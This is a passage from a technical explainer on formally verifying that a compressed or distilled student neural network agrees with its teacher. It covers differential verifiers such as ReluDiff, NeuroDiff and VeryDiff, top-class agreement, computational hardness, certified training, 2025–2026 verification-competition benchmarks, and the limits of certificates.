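The permitted gap was 1 for the digit networks, whose scores usually lie between −10 and 10. Even with this fairly loose requirement, ReluDiff had difficulty with a network of about 4,000 neurons.

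*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightened ReluDiff's bounds. When a neuron might be either on or off, ReluDiff often replaces a formula with two fixed numbers, which discards information about the inputs. NeuroDiff keeps some of this information by using sloping bounds. It also gives some uncertain differences their own symbols, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. For a small network and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers, bounding each network separately put the difference in $[-21.83, 21.12]$. ReluDiff narrowed this to $[-3.11, 2.56]$ and NeuroDiff to $[-1.65, 1.18]$.

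On the digit network with 4,096 neurons, NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to 6 grey levels per pixel, whereas an improved version of ReluDiff began to struggle at 4. The region with 6 levels has about $10^{138}$ times the volume of the region with 4, but it contains fewer than one in $10^{1000}$ of the possible greyscale pictures of that size. In another test, 24 randomly chosen pixels could take any value while the rest stayed fixed. NeuroDiff proved agreement for 99 of 100 pictures and the improved ReluDiff for one.

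*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses *zonotopes*, which describe each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables between −1 and 1. The teacher, the student and their difference share the variables for the input, so the verifier tracks how their values are related. The researchers made students by pruning, which removes parts of a network, and sometimes trained them further.

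Their tool, VeryDiff, proved agreement on 352 digit problems and 150 collision-avoidance problems. α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, proved 175 and 121. However, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on the digit problems (110 to VeryDiff's 62), so developers would benefit from using both kinds of tool. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends the technique to compare a single network's answers on slightly different inputs.

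All the students in these tests are edited copies of their teachers. A student trained from scratch, as in ordinary distillation, may have a different number of layers, and even with the same layout, its neurons may compute different features from the teacher's. Differences between paired neurons would then be large from the start. Teuber and colleagues list student–teacher training among the known uses of equivalence verification, but warn that their method may lose some of its advantage when the weights differ more. A general verifier could still treat the two networks as one large network with a shared input, though usually with looser bounds.

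### Choosing the same class

Developers of a classifier may care only that the student and teacher rank the same class first. Close scores don't guarantee this. If the teacher scores two classes 2.01 and 2.00, and the student scores them 2.00 and 2.01, each score differs by only 0.01, but the networks choose different classes.

Teuber and colleagues found that differential verification actually slowed down proofs of this kind of agreement. Where the teacher's top two scores are almost equal, even a tiny difference between the networks can change the winner, so a bound on the difference is little help. They therefore require agreement only where the teacher's confidence in its chosen class is at least $\delta$. Its score for that class must then exceed every other score by at least

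$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

When the teacher is 90% confident in a class, that class's score leads the next highest by about 2.2. If no score differs between the networks by more than 1, the lead can shrink by at most 2, so the student must choose the same class.

This weaker requirement can hold over much larger regions than small balls around known examples. The researchers tested it on classifiers for particle collisions at CERN, where networks must respond extremely quickly. VeryDiff completed 77 proofs, and α,β-CROWN completed 18. For some networks the guarantee was nearly empty, because it applied only where the teacher was at least 99.99999% confident. The approach relies on both the teacher's answers and its confidence being reliable, and it gives no guarantee where the teacher is unsure.

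### How hard the problem is

Finding a counterexample for two ReLU networks is an *NP-complete* problem. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running both networks on it. No known algorithm always finds one, or shows that none exists, in time bounded by a fixed power of the networks' size. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

According to Teuber and colleagues, the 2017 work on Reluplex, an early verifier, established this for requirements on a single network. In 2021, Teuber and other co-authors extended it to two networks whose outputs must stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The 2024 paper extends it to agreement on the top class.

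Proving agreement is hard because a verifier's bounds can leave it unclear whether some neurons are on or off. Each undecided neuron can double the number of combinations the verifier has to consider, so just 20 can produce about a million.

The theorems concern the hardest possible pairs of networks, and many actual pairs are easier. For example, ReluDiff can verify an exact copy of a teacher in one pass. The theorems imply that, unless NP = coNP, some students agree with their teachers throughout a region but no short proof of that agreement exists. Developers who can't verify one student may still be able to train another that they can verify, because they can choose a training method that favours students with few undecided neurons.

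### Training against a certified bound

Ordinary adversarial training reduces the largest error that a search finds, whereas *verified training* reduces an upper limit on the error. Dvijotham and colleagues trained two networks together for this purpose. One, the predictor, classifies images, and the other proposes the prices $\lambda$ for a certificate. With $L$ for the ordinary training loss, they minimise the average over the training images of

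$$(1-\kappa)\,L+\kappa\,\log\big(1+\zeta(\lambda)\big)$$

The number $\kappa$ sets the balance between accuracy and provability. Finding the best dual variables for every image at every step would take too long, so the second network learns to predict them. Any values give a valid bound, so a poor prediction only makes the bound looser. At the time, the method gave the best provable accuracy on MNIST and SVHN, and the researchers believed it was the first to give a useful guarantee for CIFAR10.

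If every Lagrange multiplier is zero, the method becomes *interval bound propagation*, which passes a box of possible values through the network layer by layer. The box at each layer contains every internal state that an input in the region could produce, whereas the ball in LAT may miss some. Kohli and colleagues report that this simple method is fast and, contrary to what researchers had expected, trains networks with strong guarantees.

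These experiments certify a classifier's answers near labelled images, without a teacher. The same mathematics could cover the gap between student and teacher. Developers would join the two networks at the input, keep the teacher's weights fixed and impose two requirements on each output $i$:

$$S_i(x)-T_i(x)-\varepsilon\le 0, \qquad T_i(x)-S_i(x)-\varepsilon\le 0$$

Training would then adjust the student to reduce the certified gap as well as the average one.

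Loose bounds could lead this training to a worse student. If each network is bounded separately, the outputs of the earlier example teacher, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, and an exact copy both lie in $[0,2]$, so the certified gap between them is 2. A student that always outputs 1 has a certified gap of only 1, so minimizing this bound alone would favor that student over the exact copy. Differential bounds give the exact copy a gap of 0. Developers would need tight bounds throughout training, but differential verifiers provide these only when the student is already similar to its teacher.

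### The size of networks in 2025 and 2026

Verifier developers compare their tools in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total. These five sets show the range of sizes:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Average time limit |
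|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Classifying images with vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Classifying images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Classifying large images (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

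The table lists the networks that the organisers set as problems, and tools often fail to solve a problem in time. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from the LAT experiments is about 50 times as large as even the largest of these networks, and about 90,000 times as large as the vision transformers, whose design is closer to a language model's. The most capable language models in 2026 are probably much larger.

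A useful region is also harder to define for text. The sentence classifier receives each sentence as 30 numbers. A proof about all nearby sets of 30 numbers may not cover every sentence with a similar meaning, and may cover sets that no sentence produces.

The tools are developing quickly. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, and two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The competition also introduced a file format for requirements that involve several networks, so developers can now state student–teacher agreement in a standard form.

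### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the region of inputs for which it was proved. Developers can hope to cover every realistic situation when a network has five inputs, as in collision avoidance. For images with hundreds of pixels, the proofs described above cover only small neighbourhoods of known pictures, and a student could still disagree with its teacher anywhere else.

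Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a requirement only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, but the researchers say results very close to the limit can still depend on how the computer does the arithmetic. A verifier can allow for its own rounding, as ReluDiff does by widening its bounds slightly.

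A result labelled "verified" isn't always a proof. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, sometimes reports that a requirement holds because an extensive search found no violation, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Two other tools include a method with only statistical guarantees. Verifiers can also contain programming errors, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Developers who rely on a certificate should check it with a separate program where they can.

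A student that provably agrees with its teacher shares its teacher's faults. If developers can state a minimum requirement exactly, such as never choosing a particular unsafe label, they can verify it directly on the student, so the proof doesn't depend on the teacher.
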